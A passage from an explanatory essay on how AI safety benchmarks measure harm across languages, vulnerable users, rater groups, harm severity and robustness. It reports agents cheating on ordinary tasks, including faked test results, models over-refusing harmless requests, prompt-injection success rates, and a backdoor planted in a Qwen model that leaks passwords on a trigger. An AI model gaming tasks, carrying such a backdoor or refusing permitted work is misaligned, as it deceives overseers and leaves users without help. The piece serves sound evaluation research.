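A low rate of harmful replies can also be misleading, because a model that misunderstands a request can't fulfil it. Akinode and colleagues counted replies that neither refused nor helped as "deflected". Across all the harmful requests, the average rate of harmful replies was similar in English (15.8%) and African languages (17.2%), but deflection was higher in African languages (20.1%, against 6.1% in English) and refusal was lower (62.7%, against 78.1%). On the translated requests in isiXhosa, Claude Sonnet 5 gave harmful replies 9% of the time and deflected 44% of the time. A benchmark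 that passed every reply without harmful content would give it 91%, though it refused fewer than half the requests. If the next version understands isiXhosa better, it may refuse more of these requests or help with more of them.

The judge, GPT-4.1, marks replies less reliably in these languages. It agreed with the majority of three native speakers on 80% of Swahili replies, but on only 61% of Yoruba and 57% of Amharic replies. The gap between Haiku's 2% and 58% is too large for marking errors alone to explain, but they may explain smaller differences between languages.

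Models can also be least safe in English, as Zhang and colleagues found for 22 of their 61 model configurations. Grok models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand requests explained little of this difference, since correcting for it changed the rates by less than a percentage point.

Models can look safer in one language than another partly because they help its speakers less, as with Korean. In the main part of their study, Lee and colleagues gave 14 models elaborately disguised harmful requests in English and Korean, and the average harm score was about 10 points out of 100 lower in Korean. But models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often. The disguises had probably also become less effective in translation, because their creators had refined them against American models. When the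 researchers removed the disguises, the average difference shrank to 0.9 points, but this average combined opposite results. Closed models from American companies complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while non-Korean open-weight models complied 6 points more often.

A benchmark that reports English separately can still understate the gap between English and other languages if its overall average includes English. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares each model's score on 670 English prompts with its score on all 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score 1.00 on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.65 on the English prompts and 0.53 on the full set. Its average on the other three languages is therefore (4 × 0.53 − 0.65)/3 = 0.49, so the gap between English and those languages is 0.16, a third larger than the published 0.12.

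Small tests are easy to run on any model, but they leave wide uncertainty. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe replies to 75 requests in English, but 35 unsafe replies to 375 requests (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Machines did the translating and the marking. The English result, zero failures in 75 tries, is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%.

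Developers' claims to cover many languages need checking one language at a time. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French and found that broad claims of coverage routinely did not hold for individual languages. It also cites a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski, in which simple translated requests in low-resource languages mostly no longer drew harmful replies, but longer conversations still did 42% to 71% of the time. A model can therefore pass a test of single requests in a low-resource language and still protect its users poorly. The content filter Qwen3Guard reportedly covers 119 languages, but the multilingual training data for such filters are largely machine-translated English.

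Dialects get much less attention. MultiJail and TukaBench give one result per language, so it is unclear whether the result for Arabic or English applies to someone who writes Moroccan Arabic or Nigerian Pidgin. The nearest evidence is on mixing languages within a sentence, which is common in everyday speech in much of Africa, though testers also do it to disguise requests. When Akinode and colleagues mixed English into their African-language requests, models deflected less often, but harmful replies became more common for some models and languages and less common for others. A result for standard Yoruba is therefore a poor guide to how a model responds to someone who switches between Yoruba and English.

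### The same advice for different people

Even in one language, a reply that is safe for most people can be dangerous for some. Advice to follow a strict diet may be fine for a healthy adult but not for someone recovering from an eating disorder. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge's view of a reply changes when the judge knows who will act on it.

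They used language models to help turn about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and personal finance into 48 questions that anyone might ask, six on each of eight themes such as managing debt and buying a home. They recruited people with postgraduate degrees and experience in health care or financial advice to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. The researchers kept three profiles per level for each theme, 72 in all, each with 14 facts such as age, income and debt.

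GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing any user profile. OpenAI's o3 model then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on the likelihood and severity of harm and whether the answer had adequate safeguards. It rated each answer once for a generic user and again for the person described in a profile.

| User | Health advice | Financial advice |
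|---|---|---|
| Generic | 5 | 5 |
| Low vulnerability | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4 | 5 |
| High vulnerability | 3 | 3 |

These scores are approximate averages on a scale where 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. The two-point drop for highly vulnerable users appeared for all three models and both subjects, although the answers were identical and only the information given to the judge had changed.

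A score for the generic user hides this drop, and an average over real users can hide it too. Suppose 90% of a service's users have low vulnerability and get advice that scores 5.5, while the other 10% are highly vulnerable and get advice that scores 3, which is somewhat unsafe. The average is 5.25, which is still higher than the generic score.

It would be unfair to blame a model for ignoring facts it wasn't given, and real users often explain their situation. So the researchers ran a second experiment in which they added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice, and the other used the facts that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The researchers wrote each introduction in five ways to keep one odd phrasing from affecting the result.

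The extra facts raised the rating for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. Users with medium vulnerability gained very little. The choice of list made no significant difference because the lists were nearly the same, sharing on average 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance. Users therefore seem willing to mention the right facts, although what they say they would disclose may differ from what they type.

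Kempermann and colleagues didn't check o3's ratings against those of doctors or financial advisers, and they warn against relying on the exact size of the gap. A model that has just read a list of someone's misfortunes might lower its rating whatever the advice says. Researchers could test this by adding misfortunes irrelevant to the question and seeing whether the ratings still fall. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because advice that loses a wealthy person a little money can leave a poor person without a home.

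A model can also handle missing facts well by asking for them or by saying when its advice would not apply. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tests this with questions about images. Each image and question looks harmless, but the answer could be risky given the user's age, health or emotional state. Only the judge sees these details, and a model does well if it recognises that it may be missing something important. Developers can improve this ability without collecting users' medical histories.

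### Children and people in distress

Children are one group that ordinary safety tests leave out. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions like those children aged 7 to 11 ask, on subjects from bullying to sex, and put them to 13 models. A judge model rated the replies from 1 to 5 on criteria including suitable language, emotional support and safe limits.

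When nothing in the question suggested a child, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. They did better when the wording hinted at a child, for example by mentioning a school friend. When an instruction stated the child's age, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98. So most of the models could give a suitable reply, but didn't unless they were told the child's age. Children who use an ordinary chatbot on a parent's phone get the lowest-scoring of these replies.

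The type of failure matters as much as the average. Of the replies to self-harm questions that gave no sign the user was a child, 84% refused without giving adequate guidance. A benchmark that rewards refusal could pass all of these refusals, even though they would give a nine-year-old no help. Of 65 replies about situations where a parent or relative might be causing the harm, about a quarter recommended talking to a parent or relative and added no caveat. Scores were also significantly lower in Urdu than in English, Mandarin or Hindi.

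Replies that seem kind can endanger people in distress. Weilnhammer and colleagues had a language model play users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment. Each simulated user also had a specific goal, such as getting the chatbot to agree with a false belief or help with a risky plan. The simulated users had 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and a judge model rated the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

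Ratings were worst for psychosis and mania and best for OCD. Simulated healthy users who wanted the same things got replies that were significantly less concerning, so testing only healthy users would have understated the risk. Enthusiastic agreement with a big plan may not harm a healthy person, but it can worsen mania. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistently safe across the profiles, with an average of 1.02. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, but it varied much more between profiles, so its average is a poor guide to the replies a particular user will get.

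The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so these figures don't estimate how often chatbots harm real patients. The users were also played by a model from the same company as Claude Sonnet 4.5. When GPT-5 played both user and judge instead, Claude's average rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's original score. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with those of individual clinicians (0.49), but slightly more than clinicians' scores correlated with each other (0.41).

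A bigger uncertainty is whether results with simulated users carry over to real ones. According to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, nobody has yet shown that any clinical evaluation of general-purpose chatbots predicts safety among high-risk users. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), which tests 13 models on invented conversations with Chinese teenagers, also states that a good score does not establish that a model is suitable for teenagers to use unsupervised. Even the leading models scored negatively in some cases.

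### Whose judgement defines safe

All these ratings depend on someone's idea of harm, and people disagree about what is harmful. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 637 people, recruited in about equal numbers from 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and age, rated 1,000 AI-generated images along with the prompts behind them. They scored how harmful they found each image, and how harmful they thought others would find it, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely).

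| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

When asked about harm to themselves, Black raters gave an average rating more than 50% higher than White raters did. The groups differed less when asked about harm to others. Raters often have to guess what other people would mind, and a benchmark with questions only about harm to others will record smaller differences between groups than one with questions about harm to the raters themselves.

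The higher scores from women and non-White raters do not seem to come from seeing people like themselves in the images. The researchers tested this explanation using the difference between each group's two scores, which was smaller for women than for men and smaller for non-White than for White raters. Both results stayed almost the same when they removed the 350 sexual or gender-related images from the first comparison and the 200 images about race or nationality from the second. Including a varied set of people in the test images therefore does not replace having a varied set of raters. For example, the images included children, but none of the raters were children.

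An average rating hides these differences. An image that half the raters score 0 and half score 4 has the same average as one that everybody scores 2. The direction of disagreement can also change from one image to the next. Black raters gave higher harm scores overall, but when one prompt included a racial slur against Black people, every Black rater judged the resulting image safe and every other rater judged it unsafe. About a fifth of the raters were Black, so a majority vote would have labelled the image unsafe. Adding a fixed correction to reflect Black raters' higher overall scores would have moved the result for this image even further from their judgment.

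Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) analysed the same ratings in *Whose View of Safety?* and found low agreement between raters, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Group membership explains only some of the disagreement. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater for harm to self was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The researchers had chosen images on which earlier raters were split, so people would probably agree more about ordinary images.

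Grouping raters by more than one characteristic shows differences that a single characteristic conceals. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a score above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Black raters scored 1.12 overall, but those aged 18 to 27 scored 1.39 and those aged 44 and over scored 1.06. By this measure, the younger Black raters are a much more unified group than the older ones.

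A well-known precedent for reporting by intersecting groups is *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It reported accuracy for combinations of skin type and gender, such as darker-skinned women, because separate results for women and for darker-skinned people could hide a problem for people who were both. Rastogi and colleagues applied the same idea to raters rather than to people in photographs. Intersecting groups are smaller, so results for them are less certain.

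Majority votes affect models as well as scores, because developers also use the labels for training. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups had consistent reasons for calling some items unsafe that the majority called safe. It proposes adding those groups' rules to the majority's. This would protect people whose concerns the majority overlooks, but the added rules can only make more items count as unsafe. They could not change the unsafe label on the image that only Black raters considered safe, and a model trained on them might refuse harmless requests more often.

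### When a gap is proper tailoring

Treating users differently is sometimes right. A good teacher explains where babies come from differently to an eight-year-old and to a medical student. In the tests by Arif and colleagues, stating a child's age raised the average rating by 1.67 points out of 5 because the models changed their replies. A test that required the same reply for everyone would count this improvement as inconsistency.

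Replies should be equally safe for the people who get them and for anyone else they affect. By that standard, tailoring can't excuse most of the language gaps. Instructions for forging exam results do as much damage in Yoruba as in English. Tailoring also doesn't explain why a model would refuse a harmless question in Korean after answering it in English. The drop for vulnerable users in *Safe for Whom?* has the opposite cause, since the models gave everyone the same advice when some people needed something different.

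Differences between places are harder to judge. Lee and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 gave detailed help with acquiring an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused the same request about Incheon, South Korea, citing local law. A model should take local law into account when someone asks what is legal. But an untraceable gun is dangerous in either city, so local law is a weak reason to help in Dallas.

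Tailoring also creates risks. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tests chatbots that remember earlier conversations and finds that these memories can lead them to treat a harmful request as legitimate. A test of tailoring therefore needs both questions where the advice should change with the user's circumstances, such as how to pay off a debt, and requests the chatbot should refuse however friendly the earlier conversations were, such as how to forge a document.

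## Which harms a score covers

A safety test may count a request for help forging a document and a request for help making a nerve agent as one item each, although the nerve agent could do far more harm. What a score shows about harm depends on which harms the testers include and how heavily they count a failure on each. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, explained many of these decisions when it launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026.

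### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). It combines five evaluations, four of which come from public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether a model still refuses when someone uses common tricks to make it comply.

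The harms come from a list that NVIDIA and Microsoft drew up with other companies. The list has five broad areas, and Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that it has 30 specific risk types. The table shows Artificial Analysis's examples. Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices against their interests, and sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear.

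| Area | Tested now | Planned for later |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive cyberattacks | Malicious tool calls, extraction of safety policies |
| Content | Self-harm, child safety, weapons of mass destruction and explosives | Non-consensual sexual imagery |
| Data protection | None | Disclosure of personal or training data, model theft |
| Human–AI interaction | None | Deception, dark patterns, sycophancy |
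| Bias | None | AI profiling, marginalisation |

The company chose harms that almost everyone condemns, that have no legitimate use and that its industry partners worried about most. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right reply is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because the right reply depends heavily on context.

These are good reasons for starting with other harms. If reasonable people disagree about whether a reply is biased, a bias score partly reflects the judge's own opinion. But how hard a harm is to score has little to do with how much damage it does. A model that rates job applicants from one ethnic group lower could hurt far more people than one that occasionally explains how to pick a lock. The stated reasons also don't explain every omission, since non-consensual sexual imagery is about as widely condemned as anything on the list.

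The choice of partners also affects which harms are covered. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes the list as part of a wider set of tools for developers and security teams. Patients, job applicants and parents might have put other harms first.

To get the score, Artificial Analysis combines the refusal rate on harmful requests, R, with the compliance rate on harmless ones, C, in a mean that gives refusals more weight. If the mean is arithmetic, it has the form

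S = λR + (1 − λ)C

with λ above one half. Suppose λ is 0.7. A model that refuses everything then scores 70 out of 100, and a model that answers everything scores 30. One extra point of refusal makes up for a loss of 2.3 points of compliance. A harmonic mean would give both of these models zero. Artificial Analysis justifies the extra weight on refusals by the nature of the harms, which is reasonable for weapons and child abuse. If later versions add milder harms, the same weight will be harder to defend.

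### What a high score supports

A high score is good evidence that a model refuses requests for help with cyberattacks, weapons, self-harm and child abuse, even when users try common tricks, and that it doesn't refuse too many harmless requests on the same subjects. Requiring a high score would be sensible for a public chatbot, but the score would not support using the model to screen job applications or handle medical records, because it gives no weight to bias or privacy.

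The index also tests different things for different kinds of model. Artificial Analysis wants to simulate what a motivated person could get out of each model, so it tests proprietary models through their developers' own online services. It runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers, the filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. This is a fair way to compare what attackers can obtain, because someone who downloads a model can leave the filters out.

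It is less fair as a comparison of the models themselves. If a proprietary model scores 95 and an open-weight model scores 80, the developer's filter might account for the whole gap. The company also charts open-weight models separately, and comparing models within that group avoids the problem.

A score may not apply to every copy of an open-weight model, either. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a paper covered by Help Net Security that retraining or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without making it worse at ordinary tasks. Someone can also hide a fault on purpose. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which then handed over a project's passwords whenever it encountered a trigger. A safety test without the trigger would probably have missed the backdoor. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise buyers to confirm that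 a model file matches the one its developer published before relying on any test of its behaviour.

### Why over-refusal needs its own number

Refusing harmless requests, or over-refusal, is also a harm, though usually a smaller one. For example, a pharmacist who can't get an answer about a lethal dose may make a mistake. Models that refuse more dangerous requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a test that measures only refusals would give higher scores to the models most likely to over-refuse.

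*FORTRESS* (2025), the public test behind one part of the Safety Index, measures both how well a model's safeguards resist attack and how often the model refuses harmless requests. It covers threats to national security and public safety, and pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless version. Without the pairing, a model could look helpful by answering questions about cooking while refusing everything about chemistry. Scale Labs, which hosts the test, notes that other benchmarks often measure over-refusal separately from attacks on safeguards.

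The table gives the 2025 results. Lower is better for both risk and over-refusal. The last two columns show the average of the two scores after each is subtracted from 100, first with equal weights and then with 80% of the weight on risk.

| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | Composite, equal weights | Composite, 80% on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 | 82.1 | 84.4 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 | 86.6 | 81.6 |
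| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 | 66.2 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.06 | 60.9 | 37.5 |

o1 beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet unless risk gets more than about 69% of the weight. Someone who saw only the composite wouldn't know that the order of the top two depended on this choice, or that Claude's main fault was refusing too much. The remedies for the two faults pull in opposite directions, so a developer needs both numbers to know what to fix.

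Claude's over-refusal rate of 21.8 comes from harmless prompts written to resemble dangerous ones. Most people rarely send such prompts, so Claude would have refused a much smaller share of their ordinary requests. A toxicologist might send them often, and could therefore be refused more than most users.

Some formulas prevent a model from scoring well by refusing everything. RefusalBench, a leaderboard from Applied Scientific, uses Youden's J, the share of dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0 (1 − 1), as does a model that refuses nothing (0 − 0). Grok 4.20 scored 0.97 and refused 3% of harmless prompts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.92 and refused 4%.

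Even so, these similar scores conceal that Grok refused 82% of dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, while Gemini refused 17%. The leaderboard counts more of these refusals as better, but a legitimate researcher might not. Grok also ranked first on the leaderboard despite being the worst of twelve models on AgentHarm's harmful tasks, so a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions may be a poor guide to whether it will refuse to carry out dangerous tasks.

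### The harms that benchmarks leave out

Artificial Analysis is unusual in listing what it does not test. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 72 explicitly describe their blind spots. Most of the 210 (170, or 81%) test only predefined risks. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already expect, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts until one works.

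Of the remaining seven, five borrow well-documented problems from other fields that safety testers have mostly ignored, such as models performing worse when their inputs differ from their training data. Only the other two look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

The 81% is defensible in itself, because fixed tests are the only way to compare this year's models with last year's on equal terms, and no one can write a marking rule for a harm they haven't thought of. The danger is that developers train against the known risks and then treat a good score as evidence about unknown ones. A composite of twenty such benchmarks would still leave out the unknown risks.

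Even a narrow subject can contain more harms than one test can cover. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, mapped 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism. CTC West Point, the American military academy's terrorism research centre, reports that the organisation's first benchmark run covered 26 sub-categories. The team marked nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, or about 90 per model. Every prompt was a single written question with no follow-up, which the organisation describes as close to the easiest possible exam. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, though a failure is worrying.

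AILuminate, the industry benchmark that grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent, covers more than the Safety Index. Its 12 hazards are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content and specialised advice (such as medical or legal). Privacy therefore counts towards AILuminate's overall grade, whereas Artificial Analysis considered it too dependent on context for the first version of its index.

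MLCommons, which runs AILuminate, gives the top grade to systems that break its rules in fewer than 0.1% of replies. It sets the other grades by comparison with a reference system:

| Grade | Violations compared with the reference system |
|---|---|
| Very Good | Less than half as many |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times as many |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times as many |
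| Poor | More than three times as many |

A "Good" grade is thus relative to the reference system. If that system broke the rules in 4% of its replies, a Good system could do so in anything from 2% to 6%. A system can also meet a single overall limit despite a serious weakness on one hazard. If each hazard had the same number of prompts, a system with a perfect record on eleven hazards could fail on nearly 1.2% of prompts about the twelfth and still be under 0.1% overall. AILuminate also grades each hazard separately, which helps to reveal such weaknesses.

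Other indices use much the same language for almost entirely different harms. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, which draws on the EU's AI Act, gives models preliminary grades on subjects such as human rights, democracy and historical accuracy. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 scored 76, 73 and 71 out of 100, and all received a B. These grades don't help readers judge the risk of cyberattacks, and the Safety Index doesn't help them judge the risk of election propaganda.

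### Severity and exposure

Testers who include a harm must also decide how much a failure counts. Harms differ greatly in severity and exposure, but 79% of benchmarks score safety only as pass or fail, which records neither.

Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity. Fourteen of those justify their levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the researchers' own judgement or a language model's, or give no reason.

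Ignoring severity can have a large effect. Suppose a service gets 1,000 requests that could lead to a severe harm and 1,000 that could lead to a minor one. Each severe failure causes 1,000 units of harm, and each minor failure causes 1.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, severe harm | 1% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate, minor harm | 9% | 19.9% |
| Total failures | 100 | 200 |
| Expected loss | 10,000 + 90 = 10,090 | 1,000 + 199 = 1,199 |

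Model F fails twice as often as Model E but causes about an eighth of the loss. An ordinary leaderboard would rank Model E higher, with 95% against Model F's 90%.

The obvious objection is that the costs are invented. Nobody can show that helping with a poisoning is exactly 1,000 times as bad as producing an insult. That's true, but the comparison doesn't need an exact figure. If a severe failure costs c times as much as a minor one, Model F is better whenever

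0.01c + 0.09 > 0.001c + 0.199

which means whenever c is above about 12. People who disagree about whether the right figure is 100 or a million will still choose the same model. Counting all failures equally sets c at 1, and hardly anyone would defend that figure for poisonings and insults.

The objection is stronger when plausible estimates of the relative harm fall on both sides of the break-even point, as they might when comparing helping a petty fraudster with refusing an innocent customer. A tester should then publish both failure rates and let buyers weigh the two harms themselves.

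A severity scale that is too flat can make matters worse. Many benchmarks rate harm from 1 to 5. If a tester adds up those ratings, the worst failure counts only five times as much as the mildest, and Model E comes out ahead again. Yu and colleagues ask benchmark designers to state whether the steps on such a scale are equal, grow by multiples or mark a catastrophic threshold. They point to trauma medicine and cybersecurity, which have long had standard severity scales for injuries and software flaws.

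One way to avoid weighting different harms is to rank models on severe failures alone. Scale did this on a now-retired leaderboard that used 1,000 human-written prompts. According to Scale Labs' *Adversarial Robustness*, the ranking counted only replies categorised as "high harm", although the company also published figures for harm in general. Such a ranking would correctly favour Model F in the example. But it would also favour a model that insulted every user if it had one fewer severe failure in a million than its rival.

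The frequency of each kind of request can reverse the result. Suppose the service gets only one severe request for every 1,000 minor ones, with the same costs as before. Over those 1,001 requests, Model E's expected loss is 10 + 90 = 100, and Model F's is 1 + 199 = 200. Model E is now the better choice, and the break-even cost has risen from 12 to about 12,000. In their own worked estimates, Yu and colleagues found that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk once real-world frequency is included.

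Good exposure figures are hard to get because they depend on records of what people ask, and companies that hold these records have reasons to keep them private. Exposure also means something different for deliberate misuse, because the number of dangerous requests a model gets may depend partly on how weak its safeguards are. A person who wants a weapon will look for the model most likely to help.

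Yu and colleagues estimated the annual liability from failures at around $10,000 for a medium-sized platform. The calculation is rough and relies on typical assumptions about severity. Liability is also a narrow measure of harm, because it leaves out people who never sue.

Rare severe failures are also difficult to measure. With 100 test items on the severe harm, Model F would pass every item about 90% of the time, and Model E about 37% of the time. In about a third of such tests, both models would have perfect records, even though Model E fails ten times as often as Model F. Testers who want to weight harms by severity therefore need many more items for severe harms than a benchmark with equal numbers for each harm provides.

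### How far results change from one harm to another

Older evidence suggests that models handle some harms much better than others, so a score depends on which harms it covers. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 20 commercial models on 25 adversarial prompts in each of ten domains. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. The domain averages ranged more widely, from 24.3% for privacy and impersonation to 95.7% for misinformation.

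Part of that difference must come from the prompts and the rules. The sample misinformation prompts ask whether vaccines cause autism or the Earth is flat, and any decent model can correct those claims. The privacy rule forbids, among other things, writing anything falsely attributed to a real person, which could include some harmless parody. So a score of 24.3% doesn't show that the models were four times as dangerous with private information as with false claims. It does show that a composite score depends heavily on which subjects the test covers, since a test made up mostly of subjects like misinformation would have made all 20 models look safe.

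With 25 prompts in a domain, one reply moves a model's score by four points, so the results for single models in single domains are rough. Contreras works for the company that sells the testing tool, and the company has an interest in showing that safety varies and that measuring it takes custom tests. The models tested are now well out of date.

Newer results come from Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. On 1 December 2026, it launched a public tracker of its safety tests, which covers 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with NVIDIA. Gray Swan (2026) states that it pays for these tests itself and keeps full control of the findings, though it also does private evaluations for AI companies. It keeps the test items secret so that developers can't train on them, but this secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the items represent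 the harm well.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for three new models on chemical misuse, biological misuse and cheating. The misuse figures are the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards. The cheating figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
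|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three models rank in the same order on all three harms, which is some support for summarising them in one number, though limited because two of the models come from the same company and were released together. The gaps between models also vary by harm. Gemini 4 Neon fails about twice as often as GPT-6.2 Astra on biological misuse, four times as often on chemical misuse and ten times as often on cheating. Someone estimating losses would need those ratios as well as the order.

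Models rank differently on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something that an agent reads. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 tries in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. Anthropic's models were close behind. But OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places on cheating, so no Google model ranked higher than eighth.

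An earlier comparison also suggests that the leading companies rank differently on different harms. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that on Gray Swan's injection test in the summer of 2026, attackers succeeded within 15 tries 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's newer models do better than Anthropic's on cheating. Both companies have since replaced the models in the injection test, so the comparison is weak evidence about their current ones.

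A company's name is a poor substitute for a model's own results. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A buyer who chose Gemini 3.8 Flash because other Gemini models resist prompt injection would get an agent that cheated in most runs.

Results agree better on the lowest-scoring models. Injection attacks succeeded against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. It was also the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November contest for human attackers, where 11.4% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives an injection rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot's models were also among the worst for cheating. As with fragile states, a single score is probably better at identifying the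 weakest cases than at ranking the strongest.

It also isn't clear how to average these tests. One records a single attempt, another allows 15 and a third counts runs of an ordinary task, so a 3% rate means something different in each. Exposure and severity differ even more. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's argument that the rate of cheating should be very close to zero because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. An agent with 100 such chances a day would cheat about four times at Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 4.1% and about 51 times at Grok 4.7's rate of 50.9%.

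Most of those incidents would be minor, such as a faked test result in code. Serious requests for help with biological weapons are presumably far rarer, but a single success could kill many people. The average of GPT-6.2 Astra's rates for cheating and biological misuse, 1.85%, doesn't estimate how often the model will fail in use or how much harm its failures will do.

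## Which perturbations a score covers

GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% failure rate on biological misuse covers only the attempts Gray Swan made. Other people will word their requests differently, make them late in a long conversation, or send them through software that splits a task into pieces. No system stays safe under every such change, so a robustness score means little unless readers know which changes were tested.

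### Perturbation sets

A perturbation set is the list of changes that a test tries. A survey, *A.I. Robustness* (2022), found that researchers define robustness in conflicting ways, and separated robustness to natural perturbations from robustness to adversarial ones. Language models need one more group, because the same model can run inside many products:

- Natural variation arises without anyone trying to cause a failure. Examples are a blurred photograph and an unusual phrasing.
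- A deliberate attack is a change that someone chooses because it makes the system fail.
- A change of setting leaves the request alone and alters what surrounds it, such as the earlier conversation or the tools the model can use.

The same change can belong to more than one group. A request in Chinese is natural variation if the user speaks Chinese, but an attack if the user picked Chinese because the model's safeguards are weaker in that language.

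Let s(p) be the pass rate under perturbation p, and q(p) the share of real requests that arrive in that form. Two different quantities can then go by the name of robustness:

Average robustness = Σ q(p) × s(p)

Worst-case robustness = min s(p)

The average describes what ordinary users experience as a group, while the minimum is closer to what an attacker can achieve. Testers rarely know q, so most weight every perturbation equally.

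An attacker who can choose a different change for each request can succeed more often than the model's lowest pass rate under any single change suggests. Suppose a model fails 5 of 100 requests under each of four wordings, and a different 5 each time. Its average and minimum pass rates are both 95%, but 20 requests fail under at least one wording, so the model is reliably safe on only 80. Testers can find this out only if they keep the result for every request under every wording.

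### What image classifiers showed

Researchers worked out much of this on image classifiers, which name the object in a photograph. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines two kinds of robustness. Corruption robustness is average accuracy over everyday faults such as fog and blur. Adversarial robustness is worst-case accuracy when an attacker makes small changes to images, tailored to the classifier and kept within a fixed distance b of the original.

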